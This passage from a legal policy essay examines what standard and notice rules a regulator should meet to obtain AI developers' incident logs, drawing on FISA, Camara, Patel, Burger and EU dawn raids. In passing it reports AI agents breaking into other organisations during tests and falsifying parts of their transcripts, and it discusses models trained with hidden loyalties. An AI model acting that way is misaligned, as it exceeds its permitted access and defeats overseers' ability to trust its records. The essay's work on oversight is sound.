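In Situation A, the developer is an American company that reported its own accident, and nobody suspects it of working for a foreign government. A FISA judge has to decide whom the target works for, so even proof beyond doubt that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face would give a regulator no basis for a FISA order against OpenAI.

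If FISA said "AI developer" instead of "foreign power," the required finding would screen out nothing, because it would always be true of every company in the industry. Anyone can establish that a company trains advanced models by reading its website. The required link to a place or facility would screen out nothing either. In a spying case, it separates the phone the spy uses from everyone else's phones, but a developer uses all the systems that hold its logs.

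FISA does cover Situation C, where the target is the engineer and the employer only holds the records. Under the U.S. Code, a person who is not a US person can be an agent of a foreign power if they act for a foreign power that conducts clandestine intelligence activities in the United States against US interests. The definition for US persons is narrower, but it includes anyone who knowingly and secretly gathers intelligence for a foreign power in a way that may break the criminal law. An engineer who copied a model's weights for a foreign intelligence service would very likely qualify.

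FISA orders for physical searches require the same finding about the target, so investigators can seek the engineer's stored messages as well as live ones. A surveillance order can also direct a "custodian" of records or facilities to give technical help while keeping the surveillance secret, and the law protects custodians who comply from lawsuits. A few people at the developer would have to know about the order, but the engineer would not.

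FISA would cover Situation D only if the developer's leaders were acting for a foreign government. If they want the model to be loyal to themselves, no foreign power is involved.

### Whether the Constitution requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause. It protects businesses as well as homes, but the Supreme Court has applied it much less strictly to regulators than to police. The Court also distinguishes between entering a business to search for records and ordering the business to produce them.

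In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the leading case on entry, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a San Francisco tenant could insist on a warrant before housing inspectors entered his home. On a routine annual visit in 1963, an inspector had heard that the tenant was living on a ground floor where the building's permit did not allow it. The tenant refused inspectors entry three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Court rejected his argument that inspectors also needed reason to believe that his particular home broke the housing code. A judge could find probable cause if the inspection met reasonable standards set by the legislature or the agency, based on factors such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area.

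The Court gave three reasons for accepting this lower standard, and they apply unevenly to AI developers. One was that inspectors had no other way to find many hazards, such as faulty wiring, which is invisible from the street and which residents may not notice. This reason fits AI logs very well, since even the victims of a break-in may not notice it, as in Anthropic's case. Another was that the public had long accepted housing inspections, whereas inspections of AI developers have had no time to gain that acceptance. The third was that the inspections were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime. That may be true of inspecting test transcripts, but staff messages are often personal, and in Situations B and D they could be evidence of a crime.

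On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court extended the rule to a locked commercial warehouse. Justice Clark dissented in both cases, partly because he expected judges to approve these warrants with a "rubber stamp". The majority in *Camara* answered that a judge could still check whether enforcing the code required inspecting these premises, how far the search could go and whether the inspector had proper authority. A FISA judge must find more than this about a target, but these checks would stop an official from choosing a company arbitrarily.

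In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a law that let federal workplace safety inspectors search the work area of any business it covered, without expressly requiring a warrant. The Court held that inspectors need a warrant but don't have to prove a violation to get one. Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011) explains that inspectors can typically get a warrant by showing that they chose the business under a reasonable general plan, or that enough time has passed since its last inspection. They can instead rely on specific evidence of a violation, but such evidence is often hard to obtain. NOAA's *Workplace Inspections*, a training page from the US oceans and weather agency, describes the same two routes.

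An agency does not need a warrant to order a company to hand over records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to confirm that a company is obeying the law. The agency must have authority over the subject, and the demand must be reasonably relevant and not too vague. *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) restated the rule and added that the company must be able to have a court review the demand before it suffers any penalty for refusing.

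*City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015) was decided on that last condition. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. Operators who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because operators had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The majority did not object to the duty to keep records, and it noted that officers could issue a simple subpoena without probable cause.

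Congress could let a regulator demand incident logs if it showed they were relevant, as long as the developer could go to a judge before facing penalties. Officials would normally need a warrant to enter the company and copy records from its servers without consent, but a warrant based on a reasonable inspection plan could be enough. Neither route requires probable cause to believe the company has done something wrong. Users may have separate rights in their conversations. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported in May that federal courts did not appear to have decided yet whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

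Section 5(n) of the FRONTIER Act sets no fine for refusing officials the auditor's supporting materials. Under *Patel*, this apparent gap in enforcement probably helps the provision survive a constitutional challenge, because the government would have to go to court before the developer suffered any penalty. Section 5(e), on the auditor's own access, is more open to challenge because daily fines could build up while the dispute continues. The government might reply that the auditor is a private firm hired by the developer, but a court could well give that little weight, since federal law would require the developer to hire it. A short procedure for objecting before fines begin would remove most of the risk.

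A regulator in Situation B could also obtain an inspection warrant before the developer knew about it, since the Supreme Court said in *Patel* that officials can get these warrants ex parte. The developer would learn what the inspectors were looking for when they arrived and showed the warrant. A FISA target normally never learns of the order. For most AI incidents, a regulator needs secrecy only for the hours or days before the inspection, and has little use for lasting secrecy.

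### Whether AI development is a closely regulated industry

One exception would let officials inspect without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its licence and its record of vehicles. The owner had neither. The officers checked vehicle identification numbers and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The Supreme Court upheld the search because owners in a "closely regulated" industry have a reduced expectation of privacy. For such inspections, it required a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without warrants, and a statute that limits inspectors well enough to take a warrant's place.

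A government lawyer who tried to bring AI developers within this exception would first have to show that a new industry can qualify. *Burger* offers some support, quoting an earlier mining case in which the Court said it would be absurd if new industries with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could never be subject to warrantless inspection. But the Court has been very reluctant to add industries. In *Patel* it counted only four in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Little's *Opinion analysis* read the decision as appearing to restrict the exception. Still, the remark about nuclear power means that AI is not ruled out just because it is new.

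The lawyer would then need to show that AI development is dangerous in itself. The Court refused to include hotels partly because they are "not intrinsically dangerous", even though criminals can use them. A developer could say the same about AI models, most of which do routine work for ordinary customers. But in the 2026 incidents, models broke into other organisations during tests, though nobody at the developer intended it. That danger looks more like a mine's than a hotel's, and it is probably the strongest part of the government's case.

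The argument from existing regulation is much weaker. The rules must be comprehensive enough that an owner "cannot help but be aware" of periodic inspections. The junkyard in *Burger* had to register, pay a fee and keep a book open to the police, and it faced criminal penalties for violations. New York City had also regulated junk shops for at least 140 years. American AI developers have to file some reports with California, and soon with New York, but no statute gives them reason to expect government inspectors.

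The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would help the government here, though perhaps not enough. It would bar a large developer from building or operating a frontier model without filing an annual disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would cover little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not having one would be $10,000 a day. Together with audits and incident reports, this would amount to real regulation, but private auditors would do most of the inspecting. In *Patel*, the Court gave little weight to the licences, taxes and sanitary rules that applied to hotels, because so many other businesses have similar obligations. The AI rules would be more specific, so a court could rule for either side.

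Even in a closely regulated industry, the government has to show that getting a warrant would defeat the purpose of the inspection. It met that test in *Burger* because stolen cars pass through a junkyard quickly and officers needed to make frequent, unannounced visits. Engineers can delete logs even faster, but a judge can issue a warrant ex parte, without notifying the developer, so the developer would get no more warning than it would from a warrantless visit. Los Angeles lost in *Patel* after making much the same argument about hotels falsifying their registers. A legal duty to keep logs for a fixed period would protect the evidence better than unannounced visits, with or without a warrant.

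Finally, the statute has to limit inspectors' discretion over when they inspect and what they examine. The Court has accepted inspections of mines at least four times a year and of junkyards on a regular basis. A quarterly check of specified test records could meet this requirement, but an unlimited power to ask for any log after any incident could not, because officials would decide whom to inspect and how often.

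Under present law, the argument fails at the third step because AI developers are not comprehensively regulated. Lower courts have also taken the exception's limits seriously. One appeals court, as summarised by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, revived a challenge to warrantless inspections under an animal-licensing law, partly because the industry lacked a long tradition of regulation. New York State would face a further obstacle to inspecting developers this way, because its highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

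Even if a regulator won the argument, the cases concern a business's stock and the records the law requires it to keep, so they would support inspecting mandatory test logs much better than reading engineers' messages. An inspection warrant is already fairly easy to get, so Congress would gain little from a scheme that depended on avoiding one.

### Three possible standards

If neither the foreign-power test nor the Constitution settles what a judge must find, Congress has to choose the standard. The lowest plausible standard is **relevance**, under which the regulator would have to show that the logs bear on an inquiry it is authorized to conduct. An intermediate standard would require **reasonable grounds** to believe that a serious incident has occurred. The highest would require **probable cause** to believe that someone has broken the law.

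| Standard | A: cooperative developer | B: deleted logs | C: foreign agent | D: hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to an inquiry | Met | Met | Met if the regulator's authority covers theft of weights, but could bypass FISA | Met if the regulator's authority covers hidden loyalties |
| Reasonable grounds to believe a serious incident occurred | Met by the developer's own report | Met by evidence of the incident | Met if there is evidence of copying | Depends on how the law defines an incident |
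| Probable cause of a violation | Probably not met | Met if the judge finds the tip credible | Met if the evidence is strong enough for a criminal warrant | Hard to meet without the training records |

A relevance standard works well when the developer knows about the demand and can object to it. In Situation A, the developer could argue that the regulator had asked for too many transcripts, and a judge could narrow the request. In a one-sided hearing, nobody would make that argument, and nearly everything a developer records is relevant to some question about safety. The FISA Court has already accepted "relevance" as a basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk.

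Probable cause of a violation is the most familiar safeguard, but it fits Situation A poorly. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and nobody at the developer intended the break-in. Even with a full confession that the model attacked another company, the regulator could be unable to show that anyone broke the law. Regulators investigating an accident usually want to know what happened before they decide whether anybody was at fault, so requiring evidence of fault first makes little sense.

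Situation D has a similar problem. Secretly training a model to favour the company's leaders might amount to fraud against the company's customers, but the best evidence of the training would be in the records the regulator was asking to see. Unless a former employee came forward or outside tests exposed the model's loyalty, the regulator would have to prove most of its case before it could get the evidence.

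The intermediate standard fits incidents better because the judge decides whether an event happened and leaves blame until later. The FRONTIER Act already uses a similar test, "reasonable belief", for when a company must report an incident. Congress could let a regulator apply for the related logs on roughly the same showing, so that the facts that required a company to report would also justify an official checking the report.

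The bill's list of incidents does not clearly include a hidden loyalty, so Congress would have to add it for the standard to work in Situation D. Congress could describe the incident as training a model to serve undisclosed interests against its users. The judge would still need evidence beyond a rumour, such as test results or a detailed account from someone who had seen the training data.

In Situation C, a lower standard could create a loophole. If a safety regulator could get an engineer's messages by showing reasonable grounds to believe that weights had leaked, investigators might get the messages from the regulator without ever showing probable cause that the engineer was a foreign agent. The regulator's order should therefore cover the company's records of the leak but exclude surveillance of a named employee. Investigators should have to use FISA or a criminal warrant for that surveillance.

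The intermediate standard has a precedent in the law on stored communications, which lets investigators obtain some customer records with a court order that requires less than probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which the Congressional Research Service summarises, investigators had used such an order to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Supreme Court held that the suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy in those records and that the order was not enough. The decision was narrow and did not concern company records, but it suggests caution about using an intermediate standard for anything that reveals a person's private life.

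None of the three standards is ideal for preserving evidence in Situation B. Before a judge decides whether the regulator may read the logs, somebody has to stop the engineers from erasing them. In *Patel*, the majority said that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard a hotel's register until a hearing. Similarly, a judge could issue a preservation order on reasonable suspicion, perhaps within hours of the tip, and decide on access a few days later with the developer present. Preserving the logs reveals nothing to the government, so a lower standard for that step seems reasonable.

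Under a reasonable-grounds standard, the regulator would also have missed Anthropic's incidents, which came to light only when the company searched its own test runs. To find such incidents, Congress could follow the approach in *Camara* and direct the regulator to examine a random sample of each large developer's test transcripts once a year. A judge would check that the company was due for inspection and that the request stayed within the inspection plan. These routine inspections should not extend to staff messages, because the regulator would have no particular reason to suspect anyone.

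### What to keep from FISA

The other parts of the FISA application are more useful here than its main finding. A surveillance order must specify the target, the places or facilities if known, the type of information, the means of collection and the period. An order for logs could name the incident, the models, the systems, the dates and the kinds of record. The judge would require a link between the requested logs and the incident, instead of FISA's link between a facility and a foreign agent.

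The dates an order covers would be the hardest part to get right. The period that OpenAI opened to outside investigators left out the first message boards in May, and an official who knew no more than the investigators did at the start might have asked for the same dates. FISA has a useful rule for a similar problem. When investigators do not know which phones a target will use, the order can let them follow the target to a new one. They generally must tell the court within ten days and explain why. Under a similar rule, a regulator that found references to earlier warnings could follow them into the May records, and the judge could stop it if the explanation was poor.

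The law should also keep the necessity requirement. The regulator would have to show that it had asked the developer for the logs, or explain why asking would put the logs at risk. This would exclude Situation A from the secret procedure, since the developer is already offering to help, but allow Situations B and D. The judge should decide independently whether the regulator has met the requirement. Under FISA's "clearly erroneous" test, an official's claim that a developer might delete its logs would usually be enough, and officials could say that about almost any company.

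In 2024 Congress added requirements that would suit a dispute among AI companies well. An application may rely on a media report, or on information that comes solely from a political organisation, only if it identifies the source and corroborates the information. It must also include information that could undermine the government's case. A competitor or a campaign group may have good information about a developer and a strong interest in causing it trouble, so a regulator should have to tell the judge where a tip came from and how it checked the tip.

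The protection for speech would need stronger wording. AI companies argue publicly with the government about how their models should be used and regulated. The Congressional Research Service notes a 2026 dispute that reportedly arose partly from Anthropic's attempt to stop the government from using its products for mass domestic surveillance. An official could demand a company's internal logs to punish it for such a position. Barring orders based "solely" on speech would not prevent this, because any large developer will have had some incident that the official could add to the application. A better rule would require the judge to find that the evidence justified the order without counting anything the company or its staff had said in public debate.

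## Why FISA excludes the target, and whether the reasons apply to a company

Even with a good legal standard, a judge who hears only the government can make a poor decision. Judges also hear only the government when they issue ordinary search warrants, but the person searched soon finds out and can object in court. A FISA target may never find out. A regulator could easily have good reason not to warn a developer about an order in advance, but it would need a much stronger reason to keep the order secret permanently.

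### What a target learns, and when

After an ordinary federal search, officers must leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they took, and send the judge an inventory. The owner can ask a court to return the property, and a defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence. The rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, lets a judge delay notice only where a statute allows it.

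Owners learn less when officers copy data, because the inventory may describe only the storage devices. A developer might learn that officers had copied forty drives but not which transcripts interested them. An order for logs should require an inventory that lists the datasets and dates.

FISA's notice rules are much narrower. According to the U.S. Code's *§ 1806. Use of information*, the government must notify people only if it intends to use the surveillance against them in a trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Proceedings before a "regulatory body" count, so a regulator that used secretly obtained logs to fine a developer would have to give notice. But regulators also use information to write rules, brief Congress and warn other agencies, and under FISA's rule the developer might not hear about any of those uses.

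The U.S. Code's *§ 1825. Use of information* goes slightly further for physical searches. If agents search a US person's home and the Attorney General later decides that national security no longer requires secrecy, the Attorney General must tell that person. The rule doesn't cover offices or data centres, and it sets no deadline for the decision.

Even when officials start emergency surveillance and then fail to get a court order for it, notice is not certain. The judge normally has to notify any US person named in the application. But the government can postpone the notice for up to 90 days by showing good cause in private. If it shows good cause again after that, the judge must drop the notice altogether.

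A person who is notified of the surveillance can ask a court to suppress the evidence. If the Attorney General then swears that disclosure or an adversarial hearing would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance application in private and without the defence. The judge can show the defence parts of it only if this is necessary to determine accurately whether the surveillance was legal. emptywheel's *Adel Daoud Challenges the Government's Treatise against FISA Review* (2014) quotes a 1982 decision in which a federal appeals court called disclosure "the exception".

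Adel Daoud's case shows how rare that exception is. In September 2012 Daoud, then about 18, tried to set off a bomb outside a Chicago bar, but the bomb was a fake supplied by an undercover FBI agent. His lawyers, who had security clearances, asked to see the FISA applications. The trial judge observed that no court had ever let the defence see FISA materials, but she ordered the government to hand them over. The appeals court reversed her order in June 2014. It also found the investigation lawful, but Posner, writing for the court, explained why in a separate classified opinion that the public has seen only in redacted form.

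### The argument for lasting secrecy

The argument for excluding the target has four premises: notice would defeat the surveillance, showing the target the application would expose sources and methods, a judge can test the application without the target's help, and no milder measure would work. In a spying case, all four have serious support.

Spies who learn about a wiretap will stop using the phone or use it to mislead whoever is listening. Telling the target can do harm even after the surveillance ends. A criminal investigation usually finishes with charges or a closed file, but a foreign intelligence service keeps sending people. If it learns which of its agents the FBI found, and when, it can work out which ones the FBI missed. This is the best reason for permanent secrecy, because delaying notice by a year or two would not solve the problem.

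The application may describe an informant or a technique that the government wants to use again. The trial judge in Daoud's case thought the defense lawyers' security clearances removed this risk, but Posner (2014) disagreed in *United States of America v. Adel Daoud*. He wrote that lawyers owe their clients candid communication and might accidentally reveal clues while defending them. More than 1.5 million Americans held clearances at the relevant level, so a clearance could not be enough without a need to see the particular material.

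Posner also denied that a judge always needs to hear both sides. Federal judges must decide whether a class-action settlement is fair even if nobody objects. They can reject a sentence that the prosecutor and defendant agreed on, and they check for themselves when a defendant's lawyer says an appeal is frivolous. In Daoud's case, the appeal judges questioned the government's lawyer in a closed hearing, which Posner compared to a cross-examination that could only help the defendant. The trial judge had said she could decide herself whether the surveillance was legal, so Posner thought disclosure was not "necessary".

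A subpoena is a milder measure, but it is no use against a spy. In an earlier case on the same problem, another court accepted that defendants could not show an application was false without seeing it. It still refused to order disclosure, because Congress had known of this difficulty and had chosen court review and other safeguards instead.

### Whether notice would defeat an order for logs

Most of the argument against notifying the target does not apply to a developer. A wiretap records future conversations, so a target who knows about it can defeat it by keeping quiet. Incident logs record what a model has already done, which a developer that learns of an order cannot change, though it can delete or alter the logs.

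A developer also knows that it is regulated, so it learns very little from finding out that a regulator is interested in a known incident. A foreign intelligence service learns something much more valuable if it finds out that the FBI has identified its agent.

Keeping an order secret from the developer would also be difficult in practice. A phone company can tap a customer's line without the customer's help, but an AI developer usually holds its own logs and is often the only one that understands them. Outsiders would struggle to find the right transcripts without staff to explain how the company stores them. To keep the order secret from the whole company, officials would have to break into its systems or find an outside firm with a copy. They could instead recruit a few employees and forbid them to tell their employer, but the secret would probably not last long.

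There is still a real danger that the company will delete logs, or that employees will agree on a story before anyone interviews them. Both are reasons not to warn the company in advance. Deleting the original logs achieves little once inspectors have copied them, and a coordinated story is much harder to construct once they have interviewed the main witnesses. The copying and interviews should normally take days, or perhaps a few weeks in a complicated case. Staff messages also help because they show what people said before they had any reason to prepare an account.

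Lasting secrecy would also make regulation less useful. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault in a developer's logs should want the developer to fix it quickly. Intelligence officers may sensibly leave a spy in place to learn more, but a safety regulator can rarely justify leaving a faulty test environment running for that reason.

Courts have also required notice for ordinary searches. One federal appeals court found a secret-entry warrant "constitutionally defective" because it did not provide for notice within a reasonable but short time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). Another court based the notice requirement on the rules of criminal procedure instead of the Constitution. Neither court excluded the evidence, so the target's remedy was weak, but the decisions suggest that a regulator would have trouble defending a search it never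 disclosed.

In *City of West Covina v. Perkins* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police who seize property must take reasonable steps to tell the owner they have taken it, but need not explain how to get it back. The case involved physical property. When the government copies logs, the developer keeps the originals, which arguably makes notice more important because no missing files would alert the developer.

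### Protecting an employee who speaks to outsiders

The need to protect sources applies better to AI developers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

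The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

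OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but its public statement did not specify what the researchers had done. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also responded in an internal memo. The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI punished candour or enforced a legitimate rule about confidential material, and both could be partly true.

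The dismissals may have the same effect on other employees whichever account is right. The researchers fear that the dismissals will discourage open disagreement about safety, as *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports. An engineer who read about the dismissals could reasonably conclude that talking to outsiders is risky, even those the company invited in. Employees would probably tell a regulator more if it promised them anonymity.

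However, keeping a name secret does not require a secret order. Posner himself noted that police normally conceal the names of confidential informants unless they testify, and police do this in ordinary cases where the suspect knows about the search. A regulator could do the same by splitting its application in two. The developer would get the main part, which would cover the incident, the legal grounds and the logs requested. Only the judge would read the second part, a sealed annex identifying the employee and explaining how the employee knew the facts.

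Removing a name does not always protect a source. If only four people knew that someone had deleted the access records, a detailed description of the deletion would identify the source almost as well as a name. The judge could approve a vaguer summary for the developer. FISA already lets a court order a summary for the target of a physical search, but only if the court needs the target's response to decide accurately whether the search was legal.

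The judge should test evidence in an annex more carefully because the developer cannot respond to it. In an ordinary warrant case, the judge can question under oath the officer and any witness the officer produces. A judge could question the employee in the same way, in private. The court should then keep the annex for any appeal. The Classified Information Procedures Act, as published by CustomsMobile, requires this for some closed hearings on secret evidence.

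The judge should also set a date for reviewing the seal. In 2025 a federal court rejected a government request to seal an entire search-warrant case "in seeming perpetuity" (ruling reproduced on FindLaw). The existence of the access order would not need to stay secret for years, though an employee's name might.

A secret annex only keeps the regulator's paperwork from identifying an employee. The developer may still identify them, because it controls its staff's accounts and can check who opened a file or sent a message. OpenAI says it reached its own findings through an internal investigation. A law against dismissing employees who report to the regulator would probably protect them better than secrecy, especially once their employer suspected them.

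### Whether a judge can test the application alone

Judge Ilana Rovner joined Posner's opinion in full but wrote separately about a problem it left unsolved. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), defendants can challenge a search warrant if an officer lied to get it or recklessly disregarded the truth, but they first have to identify the false statement. Daoud could not do this because he had never seen the application, and Rovner knew of no FISA defendant who had obtained a hearing on such a challenge.

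Rovner wrote that a judge can notice when an application contradicts itself but otherwise has only the government's version of the facts. Defendants, however, know what they said and did. She doubted that showing the application to a cleared lawyer would help much, because the lawyer could not discuss it with the client. A Lawfare commentary found the result in Daoud's case unsurprising but thought Posner's reasoning was quite unsatisfactory.

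Rovner's concern applies strongly to developers. Suppose the former employee in Situation B reports that transcripts disappear every night. A judge might take this as evidence that someone is destroying them, but the cause could be an automatic setting that has deleted old test data for years. The developer could settle the question by producing a single configuration file. A judge who heard only from the regulator might not know to ask for it.

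Rovner suggested a partial remedy: when an application quotes a target's emails or posts, the judge can ask for the complete originals. A judge considering a demand for logs could similarly ask for the messages or screenshots behind a tip. This would catch selective quotation, but would not reveal a fact that only the developer knew. (An outside lawyer appointed by the court could raise legal objections, but would have the same gap in knowledge.)

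A case from January 2026 shows the value and limits of having a judge review a warrant alone. Federal prosecutors wanted to search the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, for records from a man accused of unlawfully keeping defence information. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026), the judge rejected the first two drafts of the warrant over their scope and the risk to her other sources. After five hours of discussions, he approved one that covered only records received from or relating to that man since 1 October 2025.

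FBI agents searched Natanson's home the next day. A week later, she and the newspaper asked the court to return her property, and that day the judge ordered the government to preserve the seized material without reviewing it. In February, he ordered the return of everything outside the warrant's scope. He also noted that the government had not analysed a 1980 law restricting searches of journalists in its application, although he was unsure whether the law applied or would have changed his decision.

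The judge had narrowed the search considerably without hearing from Natanson, but nobody had been there to raise the 1980 law, and by the time she could object, the search was over. The pause that followed still prevented much of the possible harm, because investigators can return a device or destroy a copy but cannot forget what they have read. The same sequence would suit developers' logs. If only the government had been heard, a judge would normally let officials copy and seal the logs but not read them until the developer had had a chance to object.

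### Preserving the logs before anyone reads them

American law already treats preserving electronic records separately from reading them. Under the stored-communications statute (GovInfo), officials can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order or other legal authority, and can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval for this, because the provider hands nothing over.

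Another section, which Justia reproduces, comes closer to what a regulator would need. When officials demand a customer's stored communications, they can require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days without telling the customer. They must normally notify the customer within three days after the provider confirms the copy, and the customer then has 14 days to challenge the demand in court. The customer can therefore object before the government sees anything, but only after the provider has preserved the evidence.

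A developer that rents storage from a cloud company is in the same position as that customer. The cloud company could copy the logs without alerting the developer. An encrypted copy would be enough, because nobody needs to read the logs yet. It is doubtful that the existing section covers test transcripts and access records, since Congress wrote it for electronic communications, but a new law could use the same steps. This would not work if the developer kept its logs on its own servers.

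In that case the regulator could serve a preservation order on the developer itself. This is enough in Situation A. It might also be enough in Situation B if a few engineers are acting alone, because the company's lawyers would have strong reasons to stop them. If managers ordered the deletions, the order would work only if the people it was meant to restrain obeyed it, so inspectors would have to make the copy themselves.

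A permanent duty to keep certain logs would reduce the need for surprise. If the law required developers to keep test transcripts and access records for a year, an unexplained gap would be a violation, and the regulator would not have to prove that anyone meant to destroy evidence. The rule would work best if a separate organisation held a copy or the storage system prevented changes. Agents at OpenAI falsified parts of some transcripts, so a preserved file may still be inaccurate. The duty should not extend to all product conversations, because that would create a large store of users' private messages in case a regulator wanted them.

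If an order has to stay secret for longer, Congress could set how long notice is delayed. The federal statute on delayed-notice warrants, as reproduced by Justia, normally requires notice within 30 days of the search. A judge can extend the delay, generally by up to 90 days at a time, if the government gives an updated reason. In FISA's emergency procedure, by contrast, a second showing of good cause ends the duty to notify.

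The U.S. Code's *§ 2705. Delayed notice* lists the "adverse results" that can justify delaying notice, including danger to someone's safety, destruction of evidence and intimidation of witnesses. Most of these could arise in Situation B, where engineers might destroy logs or pressure colleagues.

Limiting delayed notice to fixed periods does not guarantee that officials will use it sparingly. The Congressional Research Service reported that courts issued close to 20,000 delayed-notice warrants in the 2020 fiscal year and allowed longer delays in more than 10,000 cases. Congress created the power in response to the September 2001 attacks, but more than 70% of the warrants were for drug cases, and fewer than 250 were for terrorism investigations. If Congress allowed delayed notice for AI incidents, officials might come to request it routinely too.

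Extensions can also turn a temporary delay into a permanent one. The press-freedom group RCFP (2019) warned that journalists might never learn that the government had obtained their emails or phone records from a provider. A Justice Department policy had limited most such delays to a year, but it allowed longer or indefinite ones in "extraordinary circumstances". A bill that a congressional committee approved in November 2025 would require the government to notify the person within five business days of a secrecy order expiring (BillTrack50). An order for a developer's logs should include a similar deadline, so that the government must give notice unless it persuades a judge to delay it again.

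### How EU competition inspectors use surprise

European Commission officials carry out unannounced inspections, known as dawn raids, of companies suspected of fixing prices or abusing a dominant position. These inspections show that a regulator can surprise a powerful company without hiding the investigation from it afterwards. The power applies only in competition cases, not under the AI Act.

Under Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009), inspectors can enter a company's premises, examine and copy business records on any medium, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They can also ask staff to explain facts and documents, and record the answers. This makes it harder for employees to coordinate their stories, since they have to respond before they have had much time to confer.

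Inspectors arrive with a written authorisation. For a compulsory inspection, the Commission must adopt a formal decision that states the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date, the penalties for resisting, and the company's right to challenge the decision at the Court of Justice. The company therefore learns what the investigation is about, but it cannot delay the inspection by promising to send the documents later.

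A company that refuses the inspection, produces incomplete records or breaks a seal faces a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximums are a $500 million fine and nearly $7 million a day in penalties, compared with $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act.

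#### When a judge is involved

Under EU law, inspectors can enter a cooperating company's business premises on the Commission's decision, without a judge's approval. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission for that help, and the Commission can apply for it in advance. Inspectors always need a national judge's approval to search homes or other places outside the company's premises. The Commission must also have a reasonable suspicion that business records relevant to proving a serious violation are there.

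The national judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask the Commission to explain in detail why it suspects the company, how serious the suspected violation is and how the company was involved. If the inspection is of a home, the judge also considers how important the evidence is and how likely it is to be there. But the judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Commission's file. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the inspection decision was lawful.

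These limits apply even in countries with stronger rules of their own. In Roquette Frères (published on BAILII), French law required a judge to authorise the investigators' entry and seizures. The Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that when the Commission asked for help, the French judge could require the Commission to explain its suspicions but could not demand the underlying evidence.

In one respect this is a weaker check than a FISA judge's independent finding of probable cause, because the EU system relies more on the company's ability to challenge the inspection afterwards. The German rail company Deutsche Bahn argued that the Commission should have obtained a judge's approval beforehand. In its 2013 judgment, which Mondaq summarises, the General Court disagreed because other "adequate guarantees" made up for the missing approval. On appeal in 2015, the Court of Justice annulled two of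 the three inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors before the first search about a separate suspicion that the decision authorising that search did not cover.

The French supermarket group Casino also challenged an inspection afterward, in a case that Lexploria publishes. In 2020 the General Court annulled part of the inspection decision because the Commission lacked enough evidence for one of its suspicions, and the Court of Justice later annulled the rest. Daoud had no comparable opportunity because he could not see what the government had told the FISA Court. But the companies won only years after inspectors had searched their premises.

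#### Limits of the European model

An American version would have to involve judges more, because inspectors would normally need a warrant to enter without consent. As in the European procedure, they could then show the warrant and a clear statement of purpose when they arrive.

European inspectors also have trouble with digital records. In a consultation document, the European Commission (2025) considered separating the power to inspect from the power to enter a building, and extending inspections to all business records, wherever a company stores them. Inspectors who enter an AI developer's headquarters may find only laptops, with the logs in a data centre on another continent. A warrant for logs should require staff to provide access to remote systems, and inspectors should bring people who know how to copy the logs.

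The Commission also considered an independent power to order companies to preserve information. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, critics argued that companies already had such duties under case law and worried about the cost and scope of new orders, while supporters thought the orders could be less intrusive than dawn raids. Supporters wanted the orders to be proportionate, limited in time and regularly reviewed, and these conditions would suit AI logs too. The Commission planned to propose reforms in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

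### How much secrecy each situation justifies

In Situation A, the regulator has no reason to hide anything from a developer that reported the incident itself. The developer should get notice of the request and a hearing if it objects. The logs may contain trade secrets or data from the company that the model attacked, so the judge can still hold part of the hearing in private (in camera) to keep that information from the public and competitors. FISA hearings are both private and one-sided, but protecting a developer's own secrets is no reason to exclude the developer.

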